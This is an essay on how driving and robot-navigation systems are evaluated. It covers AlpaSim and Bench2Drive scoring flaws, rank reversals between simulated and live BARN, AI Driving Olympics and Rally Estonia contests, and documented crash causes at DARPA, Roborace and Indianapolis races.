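NVIDIA, KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong organised the AlpaSim challenge in 2026. It combines NAVSIM's real street scenes with closed-loop driving, using neural rendering to produce new camera images as the car moves. Unlike in NAVSIM, entrants' software must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce ten plans a second.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that ranked third. Under the scoring rule the paper reports, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route corridor. Otherwise the score depends only on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the distance the human covered.

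Two planners with good NAVSIM scores did badly in this test. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 94.6 for the best version of its planner, DrivoR, and 94.8 for the human driver. The released version of DrivoR, which scores 93.7, scored zero in 217 of 433 AlpaSim scenes when Gao and colleagues ran it. WA-JEPA scored zero in 245, although it scores 91.7 on NAVSIM's second version, where the human score is 90.3 according to *SimWAM* (2026). Part of this drop may be due to unfamiliar rendered images, because neither planner had trained in AlpaSim.

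AlpaSim's scoring rule also leaves some failures unscored. It doesn't cover comfort or traffic lights, so a car can run a red light and still get full marks if it hits nothing.

A rising average score can hide a lack of progress on the most serious failures. Closed-loop training raised Gao and colleagues' average score from 0.766 to 0.908, and the number of scenes with a score of zero fell from 91 to about 35. Most of that drop came from scenes where the car left the road or its route, which fell from 56 to 16. The number of scenes with front collisions stayed at 15. In another AlpaSim experiment, in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), the average score rose even though collision rates increased slightly.

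The organisers publish a safety measure alongside a capability score. The capability score uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each entrant's ability and each scene's difficulty together. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items than the human tests the standard tools were developed for.

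The scoring software can also be wrong. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) discloses that an early version did not check for off-road driving on one of its two tracks, so those failures went unscored. In October the organisers fixed the opposite error, which gave cars a zero for leaving a corridor they had stayed in, and updated the rankings.

### Fail2Drive and unfamiliar scenes

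Better scoring can't reveal failures in situations that nobody tests. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) argue that CARLA benchmarks usually test systems on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so success may come from memory. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and traffic, but one has a standard CARLA scenario or no special event, and the other has an unfamiliar change.

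The 17 new scenario types fall into four groups. One group adds harmless distractions, such as roadworks in another lane. The other three require the car to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, slow down for animals instead of pedestrians, or do something it has rarely seen, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

The researchers ran seven trained systems three times each. The success rate, meaning the share of routes completed without an infraction, was on average 22.8% lower on unfamiliar routes than on familiar ones. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, confirms with its formula that this is a relative change. In percentage points, the average fell by about 15, from 63% to 48%.

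The driving score fell much less, by an average of 8.6%. For a system called TCP, the driving score barely changed, from 24.7 to 24.5, while the success rate fell from 39.1% to 31.4%. An infraction removes only part of a route's driving score, but it makes the whole route count as a failure in the success rate.

Small changes to familiar scenes provide the best evidence of memorisation. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it cannot fail to detect them. Its combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) was 100 at standard roadworks, but fell to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ showed the reverse pattern, falling from 33 to zero without the main sign. Both seem to have learned to change lane in response to a particular object, but not that a car cannot drive through an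 obstacle.

The largest drops are harder to interpret. Among the four strongest systems, the combined score fell by 54% on average in the group that required new behaviour, but the familiar route in those pairs has no hazard. A car that drives well on an empty road but hits a wall across it may have failed because the scene was unfamiliar or because it had never learned to wait. The new scenes were at least solvable, since a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data succeeded in 95% of them, although the researchers had extended it to handle them.

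When an animal replaced a pedestrian, or a stop sign was partly covered, the systems performed better, and the combined score for that group fell by only 7%. Memorisation is therefore a good explanation for some of the failures, but it doesn't fully account for how these systems drive.

Standard CARLA could already produce the scene without cones, so the failures exposed by removing them had been unsampled. The animals were new to the simulator, so failures involving them had been unmodelled. The researchers found both kinds of failure without driving a real car.

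### Measuring several things

Multi-metric evaluation reports separate measurements of different aspects of driving. Each of the usual measures can mislead when read alone:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Distance or share of route completed | Running a red light improves it |
| Collisions | Contacts, by type and by fault | A parked car rarely causes any |
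| Rule-breaking | Red lights, stop signs, lane departures | It covers only the rules in the scoring software |
| Comfort | Acceleration and jerk felt by passengers | Standing still is perfectly comfortable |
| Control smoothness | How abruptly steering, braking and successive plans change | A car that reacts too slowly looks smooth |
| Delay | Time from sensing to acting, including tail latency | It depends on the computer running the test |

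Gao and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark. Openpilot had the best collision and time-to-collision scores of the seven systems they compared, but it often stalled and completed only about a fifth of its routes on average. Standing still distorted its safety scores, which are misleading unless the reader also knows how far it drove.

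Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found a more serious version of this problem in Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 CARLA routes. Its comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent stationary. The scoring software assumed ten measurements a second when the simulator recorded twenty, and compared degrees with limits set in radians, a 57-fold error, so moving cars almost always failed the comfort test. The benchmark also scored comfort for each second of the drive, so a stuck car kept accumulating seconds that counted as comfortable. When the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

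They also found that Bench2Drive's harness could override a system's steering and steer towards the next point on the route instead. On ten test routes, UniAD and a similar system, VAD, had driving scores of 53 and 52. With the override switched off, UniAD's score fell to 20 while VAD's stayed at 52. A baseline that ignored its sensors and followed the route at a constant speed had scored 49. More metrics might not have revealed UniAD's poor steering, because the harness corrected it before it could cause a measurable failure.

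Another problem with HUGSIM, as *TerraTransfer* (2026) points out, is that its standard score is based on the path a system plans, which may differ from the path the car then drives.

### How weights choose the winner

Combining several measures into a total requires weights. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' results for three systems show how much the choice can matter. TFv6 has a driving score of 94.5 and a corrected comfort score of 29.2. SparseDriveV2 has 87.2 and 50.3, and Orion has 75.3 and 76.0. A weighted average of the two measures gives these totals:

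| Weight on comfort | TFv6 | SparseDriveV2 | Orion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **87.9** | 83.5 | 75.4 |
| 30% | 74.9 | **76.1** | 75.5 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 68.7 | **75.7** |

Each of the three systems comes first under one choice of weights. With equal weights Orion comes first, although it succeeds on only 51% of routes compared with 86% for TFv6. The ranking also depends on how comfort is defined. With Bench2Drive's original comfort scores, TFv6 comes first at every weight.

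Weights do not always matter this much. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their ranks when all weights were set equal. A system that scores better than another on every measure will rank above it under any positive weights. And when all systems score nearly the same on a measure, as they do on comfort in NAVSIM, its weight has little effect on the ranking.

Anyone who wants to weight the metrics differently may need each scene's results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating a NAVSIM total from the published averages, because the benchmark multiplies the terms within each scene before averaging. The averages do not show whether collisions and poor progress occurred in the same scenes.

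### A profile or a verdict

These problems are a reason to publish each measure separately, as a profile, instead of a total. A profile would distinguish the car that hit a pedestrian from the one that stopped halfway. It would also let a city bus operator and a delivery company apply different priorities to the same results, and let developers see what to fix.

Defenders of a single score can reply that reporting several metrics only postpones the decision. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Ecosystem* notes that buyers use leaderboard numbers to choose suppliers, investors use them to judge companies, and governments increasingly refer to evaluations in policy. A regulator must approve or refuse a vehicle. If the testers don't weigh the metrics, someone with less expertise will have to, and a manufacturer can advertise whichever metric makes its product look best.

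A regulator can reach the verdict that a decision needs without averaging the measures. It can set a separate minimum for each one, so that fast progress cannot compensate for hitting people. If the rule required no pedestrian collisions and completion of at least 90% of the route, both cars with a score of 50 would fail, and the regulator could state the reason for each.

Minimums have drawbacks as well. Someone still has to choose them, and a system just below one fails while an almost identical system passes. Adding more measures also makes a good system more likely to fail one by chance. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a good car 5% of the time, the car fails at least one about 40% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to set minimums for a few serious failures, rank the systems that pass by a weighted total, and publish the full profile with the results of individual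 runs.

### Live testing and better scoring are separate improvements

Physical competitions often score several measures at once, so it is easy to mistake failures exposed by better scoring for failures exposed by using a real car. Testers can add the same measures to a simulation. For example, they can compute Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' corrected comfort score from the logs of simulated drives alone.

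The car on the wet bridge shows how the two improvements differ. In the earlier case, it starts braking 30 metres from the van and must stop at least two metres away. In a simulator that gives the wet deck dry grip, it stops six metres from the van, so it passes whether the testers record only collisions or also measure the remaining gap. On the real bridge it stops 0.9 metres away, which still passes if the testers record only collisions. The failure appears when they measure the gap on the real bridge, or in a simulator with the correct grip.

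Testers can check whether they needed the live trial to find a failure by applying the new scoring rule to the old simulation logs. They can also score the live runs with the old rule to see whether they needed the better scoring.

Some measures are still realistic only when taken on physical equipment. A simulator can calculate jerk, but if its vehicle model omits tyre slip and suspension, the result may differ from what a passenger would feel. Similarly, delays measured on a workstation may differ from those on the car's own computer.

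## Whether simulation and live trials rank systems in the same order

A test can give every system an inaccurate score and still rank them in the right order. If a simulator misses ten crashes that each car would have in real driving, every car looks too safe, but the safest car still ranks first. A correct ranking may be enough for a developer choosing which version of its software to install, or for a competition choosing its finalists.

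A **rank reversal**, which racing researchers call a performance flip, occurs when a system that beats another in simulation loses to it in the live trial. It happens when the difference between simulation and reality hurts one system more than the other. For example, Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a small electric car in four kinds of test. On the hard course, the modular system beat the camera network in software-only simulation but lost to it on the real track.

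Several robot competitions score the same teams both ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

### The BARN Challenge

The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge has taken place every year since 2022 at a large robotics conference. Each team writes software to drive a Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, through a dense field of obstacles without touching any. The organisers invite teams to the live final based on their results in a simulated qualifier. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the first contest in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, and their reports on the next four have the same title.

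Teams practise on 300 public courses. The organisers then run each entry ten times on each of 50 hidden ones, which makes 500 runs. The score for a run is

score = S × OT / clip(AT, 4·OT, 8·OT),

where S is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise, AT is the time it took, and OT is the time the shortest path would take at the robot's top speed of 2 metres per second. The clip function treats any time below 4·OT as 4·OT and any time above 8·OT as 8·OT. If the shortest path is 10 metres long, OT is 5 seconds. A robot that arrives after 40 seconds or more scores 0.125, one that takes 30 seconds scores 0.167, and one that takes 20 seconds or less scores 0.25, the maximum.

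Because of this cap, an average score implies a minimum success rate. A team that averages 0.2415 must have succeeded in at least 0.2415 / 0.25, or 96.6%, of its runs.

For the live final, the organisers built three courses, one after another, from about 200 cardboard boxes. Each had an obvious route, but in places the robot had only a few centimetres to spare. The organisers had planned to run the qualifying software unchanged, but none of the three finalists' systems could finish a trial without a collision, so they gave each team 30 minutes to tune its software on each course. Each team then had another 30 minutes to run up to five timed trials, and its best three counted.

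| Team, 2022 | Simulation score | Implied success rate in simulation | Live successes after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 0.2415 | at least 96.6% | 2 of 9 |
| UT Austin | 0.2310 | at least 92.4% | 8 of 9 |
| Virginia | 0.2200 | at least 88.0% | 4 of 9 |

Temple ranked first of the three teams in simulation but last in the live trials, while the other two teams each moved up one place. The squared rank differences sum to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 − 36/24, or −0.5.

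Temple had trained a neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians, using a smaller robot than the Jackal, and entered it without retraining. Most of its live collisions were grazes along the robot's side. The team blamed the size of the training robot and the tightness of the physical courses, which were all tight, whereas the simulated ones ranged from open to dense. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same network steered a full-size simulated Jackal through nearly all of its 500 runs. If tightness was the main cause, these failures were unsampled or undersampled in simulation. The organisers could check this by re-ranking the entries on only the densest of the 50 hidden courses. If Temple came last there too, the reversal would have been visible without a real robot.

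Tuning also favoured some kinds of software over others. UT Austin used conventional planning methods with many adjustable settings. The team spent the first 20 minutes of a session looking for settings that worked, then completed three slow and safe trials before trying to go faster. Most of the fast trials failed. Temple could not retrain a network at the venue. It improvised a backup rule that turned the robot away from close obstacles, but could not find settings for the rule that worked along a whole course. The live ranking therefore depended partly on how far a team could adapt its software in under an hour, which the qualifier did not measure.

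### The next four contests

In 2023 the simulation and physical rankings nearly matched. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that a team from KU Leuven and Flanders Make succeeded in all nine of its counted trials, even though the organisers had cut the tuning time to 20 minutes and the courses were harder than the year before. In 2024 the organisers doubled the maximum simulation score to 0.5 by rewarding times down to 2·OT, and made the physical courses harder again (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

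| Year | Team, in order of simulation score | Simulation score | Live successes | On courses 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | KU Leuven and Flanders Make | 0.2490 | 9 of 9 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 2023 | Inventec | 0.2445 | 6 of 9 | 3, 3, 0 |
| 2023 | Almeria | 0.2439 | 5 of 9 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 2023 | UT Austin | 0.2424 | 3 of 9 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 2023 | Temple | 0.2290 | 0 of 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2023 | Virginia | 0.2237 | 4 of 9 | 3, 0, 1 |
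| 2024 | LiCS-KI | 0.4762 | 6 of 9 | 3, 3, 0 |
| 2024 | AIMS | 0.4723 | 5 of 9 | 2, 0, 3 |
| 2024 | EIT-NUS | 0.3795 | 0 of 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2024 | MLDA_EEE | 0.2476 | 5 of 9 | 3, 2, 0 |

Temple's zero in 2023 is not comparable with the other results. The team could not travel, so the organisers ran its qualifying software without tuning, and it failed all 15 trials. Temple had accepted a lower simulation score that year to work on the gap between simulation and reality. An untuned run is a harsh test of whether that work helped, since the organisers say no team's qualifying software worked well enough to run unchanged.

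In 2024 MLDA_EEE had the lowest simulation score of the four finalists, about half the leader's, but finished second in the live trials. MLDA_EEE and AIMS each had five successful trials, and MLDA_EEE ranked higher because its successful trials took less time on average, 79 seconds against 109. Xiao and colleagues call this comparison unfair. Three of AIMS's successes were on the third and longest course, which no other team completed, and this raised its average time.

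The organisers then tried to measure software as submitted. The first course in 2025 allowed no tuning. One team, RRSL, finished all five of its trials there and the other three teams finished none, according to Xiao, Xu and colleagues' report on the fourth contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*. The organisers then allowed tuning again, but added one untuned "cold trial" per course that could earn a bonus success. They also stopped counting a graze as a collision unless the box moved.

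| Year | Team, in order of simulation score | Simulation score | Live successes | On courses 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | RobotiXX | 0.4873 | 3 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 2025 | EW-Glab | 0.4736 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2025 | RRSL | 0.3558 | 7 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 2025 | Virginia | 0.3475 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2026 | IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 2026 | EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 2026 | UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
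| 2026 | Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 |

RRSL came seventh in the 2025 qualifier, scoring lower than the best of the sample programs the organisers provide to help teams get started. It then won the final with more than twice as many successes as the runner-up. The simulation winner, FSMT, did not attend.

In 2026 IN2BOT won both stages. But Xiao, Xu and colleagues' report on the fifth contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, describes severe wireless interference from a robot race held next to the courses. After two courses, EW-Glab led by five successes to four. On the third, IN2BOT had an uninterrupted session and succeeded three times. EW-Glab competed during one of the race's semi-finals, could not connect to its robot for most of its time, and had no successes.

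In 2026, simulation and live trials ranked the systems in almost the same order, but simulation poorly predicted how often the robots would fail. UFAM + INDT's simulation score implies a success rate of at least 96%, but its robot completed none of its live trials. IN2BOT's score implies at least 99.5%, but its robot failed all three of its cold trials. Only one of the twelve cold trials that year succeeded.

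### How much the correlations can show

The published results give these correlations. The last column is the share of all possible finishing orders that would agree with the simulation order at least as well as the actual one did.

| Year | Teams | Spearman's ρ | Orders that agree as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | −0.5 | 83% |
| 2023 | 6 | 0.83 | 3% |
| 2024 | 4 | 0.4 | 38% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.0 | 54% |
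| 2026 | 4 | 0.8 | 17% |

Only the 2023 figure would be surprising if simulation and live results were unrelated, and it rises to 0.9 if Temple's untuned robot is left out. The other figures are based on so few teams that a change of one place alters them a lot. In 2024, ρ would have been 0.8 if AIMS had won the tie-break. In 2025, a tie between EW-Glab and Virginia also went to the faster team, and ρ would have been 0.4 instead of 0 if the slower team had won it.

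Comparing the teams in pairs makes better use of the data. The five finals contain 36 pairs of teams, two of which tied on live successes. In the other 34, the team with the higher simulation score did better live in 26 and worse in 8. If the simulation and live rankings were unrelated, about half of these pairs would reverse. Just under a quarter did, so the qualifier did partly predict the final results. The pairs are not independent, though, because one unusual team can account for several reversals, as Temple did in 2022 and RRSL did in 2025.

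Some features of the contest probably make the agreement look worse than it is. The organisers invite only the leading teams, and telling the top few apart is harder than telling good software from bad. The cap also narrows the gaps between the leaders' scores, since a robot gains nothing by going faster once it reaches the maximum. In 2023 Inventec beat Almeria in simulation by 0.0006, which is about the effect of one failed run, since each failure in 500 runs costs a team up to 0.0005.

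Dropouts could also raise or lower the measured agreement, because teams may withdraw for reasons related to how their software would have performed. KKato, third in the 2026 qualifier, travelled to the final but withdrew because it couldn't get its software working on the real robot. Placing KKato last would lower that year's correlation from 0.8 to 0.6.

The most serious problem is that the two stages do not test the same thing. The physical courses differ from the simulated ones, and teams change their software in between. Inventec replaced its forward safety check for the 2023 final. In 2024 LiCS-KI added a safety layer and a mapping program that it had not used in simulation. The Almeria team noted that its software had the goal's coordinates in simulation but not in the final, where the task was closer to exploration. A reversal in rank may be due to the course, the software changes,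 the tuning or the real robot, so it does not meet the standard set out earlier for showing that a live trial found something new.

Untuned trials keep the software fixed, but almost every robot fails them, so there are few successes to rank. In 2025, the only team that could finish the first course untuned was third of the four finalists in simulation. In 2026, the team in second place had the only successful untuned trial.

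### The AI Driving Olympics

*The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which small robots with a single camera follow a lane through a model town made of road tiles. About 110 people sent in around 2,000 entries. The organisers scored them in simulation and ran the five best lane-followers live in the final, where each drove from five starting positions. The driving software ran on a separate computer that received the robot's camera images and returned commands over Wi-Fi.

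The robots covered three tiles or fewer in 24 of the 25 live runs, and the median run lasted three seconds before the robot left its lane. The organisers suspected that differences in lighting and the crowd visible behind the track caused the failures.

| Finalist, in order of simulation performance | Method | Tiles covered in five live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Gao | Reconstructs the lane, predicts its curvature, steers along it | 18 |
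| SAIC Moscow | Reinforcement learning with a simple controller | 7 |
| JetBrains | Reinforcement learning | 4 |
| Jon Plante | Hand-written image processing and a table of commands | 9 |
| Vincent Mai | An existing lane-follower with new settings | 6 or 9 |

The published total for Mai is 9 tiles, but the five rounds add up to 6. The correlation between simulation and live results is 0.2 if Mai's total is 9 and 0.5 if it is 6. The simulation winner also won live, but only because of one run of 12 tiles. Without that round, Plante would have come first with 8 tiles, and Gao would have tied with SAIC Moscow on 6.

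Among the other four, the two teams that used reinforcement learning, JetBrains and SAIC Moscow, had beaten Plante and Mai in simulation. In the live trial, JetBrains finished behind both, and SAIC Moscow finished behind Plante and, if the published total is right, Mai. SAIC Moscow had trained with domain randomisation but found that this was not enough to make its network work on real images.

Zilly and colleagues describe what looks like a clearer reversal, though it comes from outside the final. A lane-follower from their project had worked on real robots since 2016 but did poorly in the contest's simulator, so a competition that chose its finalists by simulation would have rejected it. But they publish no scores for it in either setting, and it did not drive in the final. Mai's entry, which started from the project's standard lane-follower but used different settings, performed about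 as badly as the rest. Mai reported that the settings were sensitive to lighting and to the individual robot, and that those that worked best in simulation worked poorly on the real robot. The old lane-follower might have done better with its original settings, or might also have struggled in an unfamiliar hall.

The simulated ranking also had weaknesses. Each entry drove 20 times on a single public map. With 2,000 entries, some were likely to reach the top by fitting that map closely, and the organisers thought that several finalists had done so. An early version of the scoring rule measured speed rather than progress along the lane, so one entry in a related event got a high score by spinning in circles.

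The project later built automated indoor test tracks. In *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, Daniele (2023) reports that two of these tracks, in Zürich and Chicago, gave similar results. Daniele also reports that results varied more when the same software ran on three robots than when it ran repeatedly on one. A live ranking based on a handful of runs can therefore partly reflect which robot each team received.

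### Rally Estonia

Simulation and live driving ranked systems in the same order in a University of Tartu student contest with a full-size car. The university's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results* describes how 27 students trained neural networks on about 500 kilometres of recordings from rally stages. The organisers first tested the networks in Vista, a simulator that starts from a real recording and shifts the camera's viewpoint as the network steers. Straying more than a metre from the recorded path counted as a crash. The best five teams' networks then drove a real car along a 4.5-kilometre stretch of rally road in both directions. The organisers counted disengagements, which here meant moments when the safety driver felt it necessary to take over.

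| Team | Crashes in simulation (best entry) | Disengagements in 9 km |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 167 | 1 |
| RallyPilot | 202 | 3 |
| Snake | 208 | 3 |
| Benatas | 208 | 3 |
| kkh | 209 | 4 |

The organisers concluded that the simulated and real results were correlated. The rank correlation (ρ) is 0.92 if only the counts are used and ties are kept. The contest's rules break ties in favour of smoother steering, which gives a ρ of 0.7 or 0.9, depending on which of Benatas's two entries with 208 crashes represents the team.

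The two rankings agree, but the differences between teams were small. The same team came first in simulation and on the road, and the same team came last in both. The other three all needed the same number of interventions. If the winner had needed two more, four teams would have tied. The organisers thought the task was too easy to separate the teams.

Simulation separated the full set of 30 networks much more sharply. Three crashed more than 1,400 times, and none of the others crashed more than 255 times. The correlation would probably have been stronger if those three had also driven the real car, but letting a network with 1,600 simulated crashes steer it would have been reckless. Using simulation to choose which networks to test in a real car excludes the ones that simulation is most likely to be right about.

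### What separates agreement from reversal

Machine learning could be the cause of these reversals. A trained network can exploit details of its simulator that do not exist on a real robot, and it has few settings that an engineer can adjust on the day. The 2022 BARN final and the 2018 contest both fit this explanation. Xiao and colleagues suggested that simulated and live rankings might have matched better in 2023 because fewer entries used machine learning.

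Later results do not fit it. LiCS-KI won both stages in 2024 and had the fastest average live time. It used a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained to copy the 2023 winner's planner. Every finalist in 2025 used conventional methods, and that year's simulation order did not predict the order in the final. In Rally Estonia, every entry was a neural network.

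The source of the training and test data may matter more. Rally Estonia's networks learned from real camera images, and the simulator showed them slightly altered real images. The 2018 reinforcement learners trained on rendered images and were then tested with a real camera in a noisy hall. LiCS-KI is an intermediate case. It trained in simulation, but on laser scans, which are easier to simulate than camera images, and with random noise added to the demonstrations. But Temple's network also used laser scans, and it dropped from first to last.

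How close a task comes to the robot's limits probably matters too. A rally car half a metre off its line is usually still on the road, but when a Jackal has only a few centimetres on each side, an error in its estimated position that would be harmless on an open course makes it collide. RRSL's 2025 software and IN2BOT's 2026 software both used fuzzy logic, a control method designed to cope with imprecise measurements. Xiao and colleagues take the two teams' wins as a sign that the method suits tight courses. In simulation, RRSL gained little from it and finished seventh, while IN2BOT finished first. The method alone therefore does not explain why simulation and the live trials had different winners in 2025 and the same winner in 2026.

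These explanations are hard to test against one another because there are only seven contests, five of them from one series, and they differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would freeze the software, scan the physical courses into the simulator, and run every entry many times both in simulation and on the physical courses. It would also include some entries from the middle and bottom of the simulation ranking, if they could drive safely. The BARN organisers already have most of what they would need: a standard robot, an entry format that runs in both settings, and courses made of boxes, which the robot drives through at walking pace, so a collision does little damage.

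For now, the main practical risk is using simulation to decide who gets a live trial. In 2024 the organisers invited the top four teams from the qualifier. Had they done the same in 2025, seventh-placed RRSL would not have been invited, and nobody would have learned that its software was the only one that could drive the first course without tuning. A cut-off that removes only the clearly bad entries, like the three networks in Estonia with over 1,400 crashes, carries much less of this risk than one that picks a winner from scores that differ by a single run.

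## What full-scale driving competitions exposed

If a team traces the cause of a single crash and publishes it, readers can learn why the system failed, whereas a ranking shows only that it did worse than another. Full-size driverless cars have crashed and stalled at competitions since 2004, and the published explanations range from a joint investigation by two universities to one line in a press report.

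### DARPA's races, 2004 to 2007

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the first of these competitions in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. It gave teams the route as a list of coordinates about two hours before the start. No vehicle finished the roughly 230-kilometre course, and the best covered about 12 kilometres. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a second desert course of about 212 kilometres. Researchers from those five teams later founded or led research at the companies that commercialised driverless city cars, according to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), a paper by a later racing team.

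The Urban Challenge of November 2007 required driverless cars to deal with traffic, which neither desert race had done. The cars drove on the streets of a disused air base in California, where they had to obey traffic rules among human drivers and one another. For each mission, DARPA gave them a list of checkpoints, and the cars had to plan their own routes between them.

About halfway through the event, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, collided at low speed. The two teams investigated together and reported causes in both designs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Skynet was hesitating because its software had matched sensor readings to the wrong objects and produced an obstacle that did not exist. Talos pulled out to pass. Its software could not recognise a slow-moving vehicle as a vehicle, so it treated Skynet as part of the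 fixed surroundings and cut back in as Skynet moved off. Neither car anticipated what the other was about to do, and the planning software gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping clear of other vehicles. Human drivers at low speed can often resolve such an encounter by eye contact. The teams suggest that radio messages between cars might serve the same purpose, although a radio link can fail or be attacked.

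The collision combined two kinds of missed failure. The encounter itself was probably unsampled, since either team could have scripted a simulated car that stopped and started for no visible reason. The phantom obstacle would be an unmodelled failure in a simulator that gives the driving software the true position of every object, because such a simulator cannot produce one. However, the study investigated an accident and did not compare a simulated pass with a live failure.

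### A wall at Thruxton

Roborace was a British series in which university teams wrote software for identical electric race cars. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing, describes Roborace's 2020–21 season as time trials with one car on the track at a time. The organisers' software added virtual obstacles, and a car that hit one received a time penalty.

In October 2020, at the Thruxton circuit, an autonomous car entered by the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology pulled away from the start line, turned hard right and struck the pit wall. CarAdvice's *Roborace autonomous car slams into pit-wall before reaching first corner* quotes an online explanation from a person who claimed to belong to the team. According to that person, the fault arose earlier, while a human was driving the car round its initialisation lap. Something during that lap apparently turned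 the steering signal into "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. The steering then locked fully to the right and was still locked when the software took over.

The team had written checks on its data, but The Drive's *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (2020) reports that the checks covered only valid numbers. This mistake is easy to make because, in standard computer arithmetic, every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A program that only rejects steering angles above the maximum or below the minimum will therefore accept NaN.

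According to Hackaday's *Fail Of The Week* (2020), the team had never seen the invalid value, NaN, in testing. An engineer could have found the missing check at a desk by sending NaN to the steering module, so this was an unsampled failure. At the live event, the NaN appeared, for unknown reasons, during the handover from a human driver to the software, a phase that a simulated lap can easily leave out.

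### Indianapolis

The Indy Autonomous Challenge began in 2019 with more than 40 universities and held simulated races before its first live final, at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in October 2021. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wrote in *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) that racing would create far more unstructured encounters between vehicles than tests of city driving. Each of the nine cars in the first final drove alone, so there were no such encounters. Each car had to complete two laps as fast as possible, with a separate obstacle-avoidance test. TUM won a million dollars with an average speed of almost 219 km/h.

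A car built by students from Waterloo, MIT, Pittsburgh and Rochester crashed before completing its warm-up lap. University of Waterloo's *No regrets despite Indy crash* attributes the crash to a GPS failure that sent the car left into an infield wall. If the position estimate jumps ten metres to the right, the steering controller turns the car left, even though the car was already on its intended line.

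This crash is poor evidence that the race revealed anything new, because the team had already had GPS trouble that day and decided to run anyway. Simulators can also represent a false position, as Lambertini and colleagues' fault-injection tests show. The team has not said publicly whether it ever simulated one.

Waterloo reports that four teams crashed or failed to finish with similar problems. It includes PoliMOVE, the car from Politecnico di Milano and the University of Alabama, which reached 253 km/h before it hit a wall. But in Politecnico di Milano's *Indy Autonomous Challenge*, the team's leader, Sergio Savaresi, says the engine's control unit lost its connection with the unit that controlled steering and brakes. The two accounts put the crash in different categories, because a simulator can imitate a GPS fault, which belongs to the sensing layer, by altering a number, while a broken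 connection between two control units can't occur in a simulation that contains neither unit. A third car, from a team led by the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, slowed dramatically on its second lap. Waterloo attributes this to a programming error but gives no further detail.

A better-documented crash at the same track involved a team that had only 11 hours of practice. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) traces the crash to the middleware, the software that carries messages between programs. The driving computer sends the car's low-level controller a counter that goes up with each message, so the controller can tell whether the computer is still working. The middleware froze intermittently, which made the counter arrive late, and the controller switched to an emergency mode that applied the brakes and held the last steering command.

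The car was leaving the second turn, so the last command was to turn left. At 50 metres per second on a bend with a 250-metre radius, a car with its steering held moves about five metres sideways in the first second, relative to a car that straightens up. The emergency mode would have been harmless on a straight. The team's simulator could have revealed this crash only if it modelled both the delay at that point on the track and the low-level controller's response to it.

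### Abu Dhabi and the problem of rivals

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, or A2RL, puts several driverless cars on the track together. ASPIRE, part of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, supplies identical cars based on a Japanese single-seater, and the teams write the software. At the first event, in April 2024, eight teams came to Yas Marina, Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 circuit, for a time trial, two-car duels and a four-car final. Teams could not intervene once a session started.

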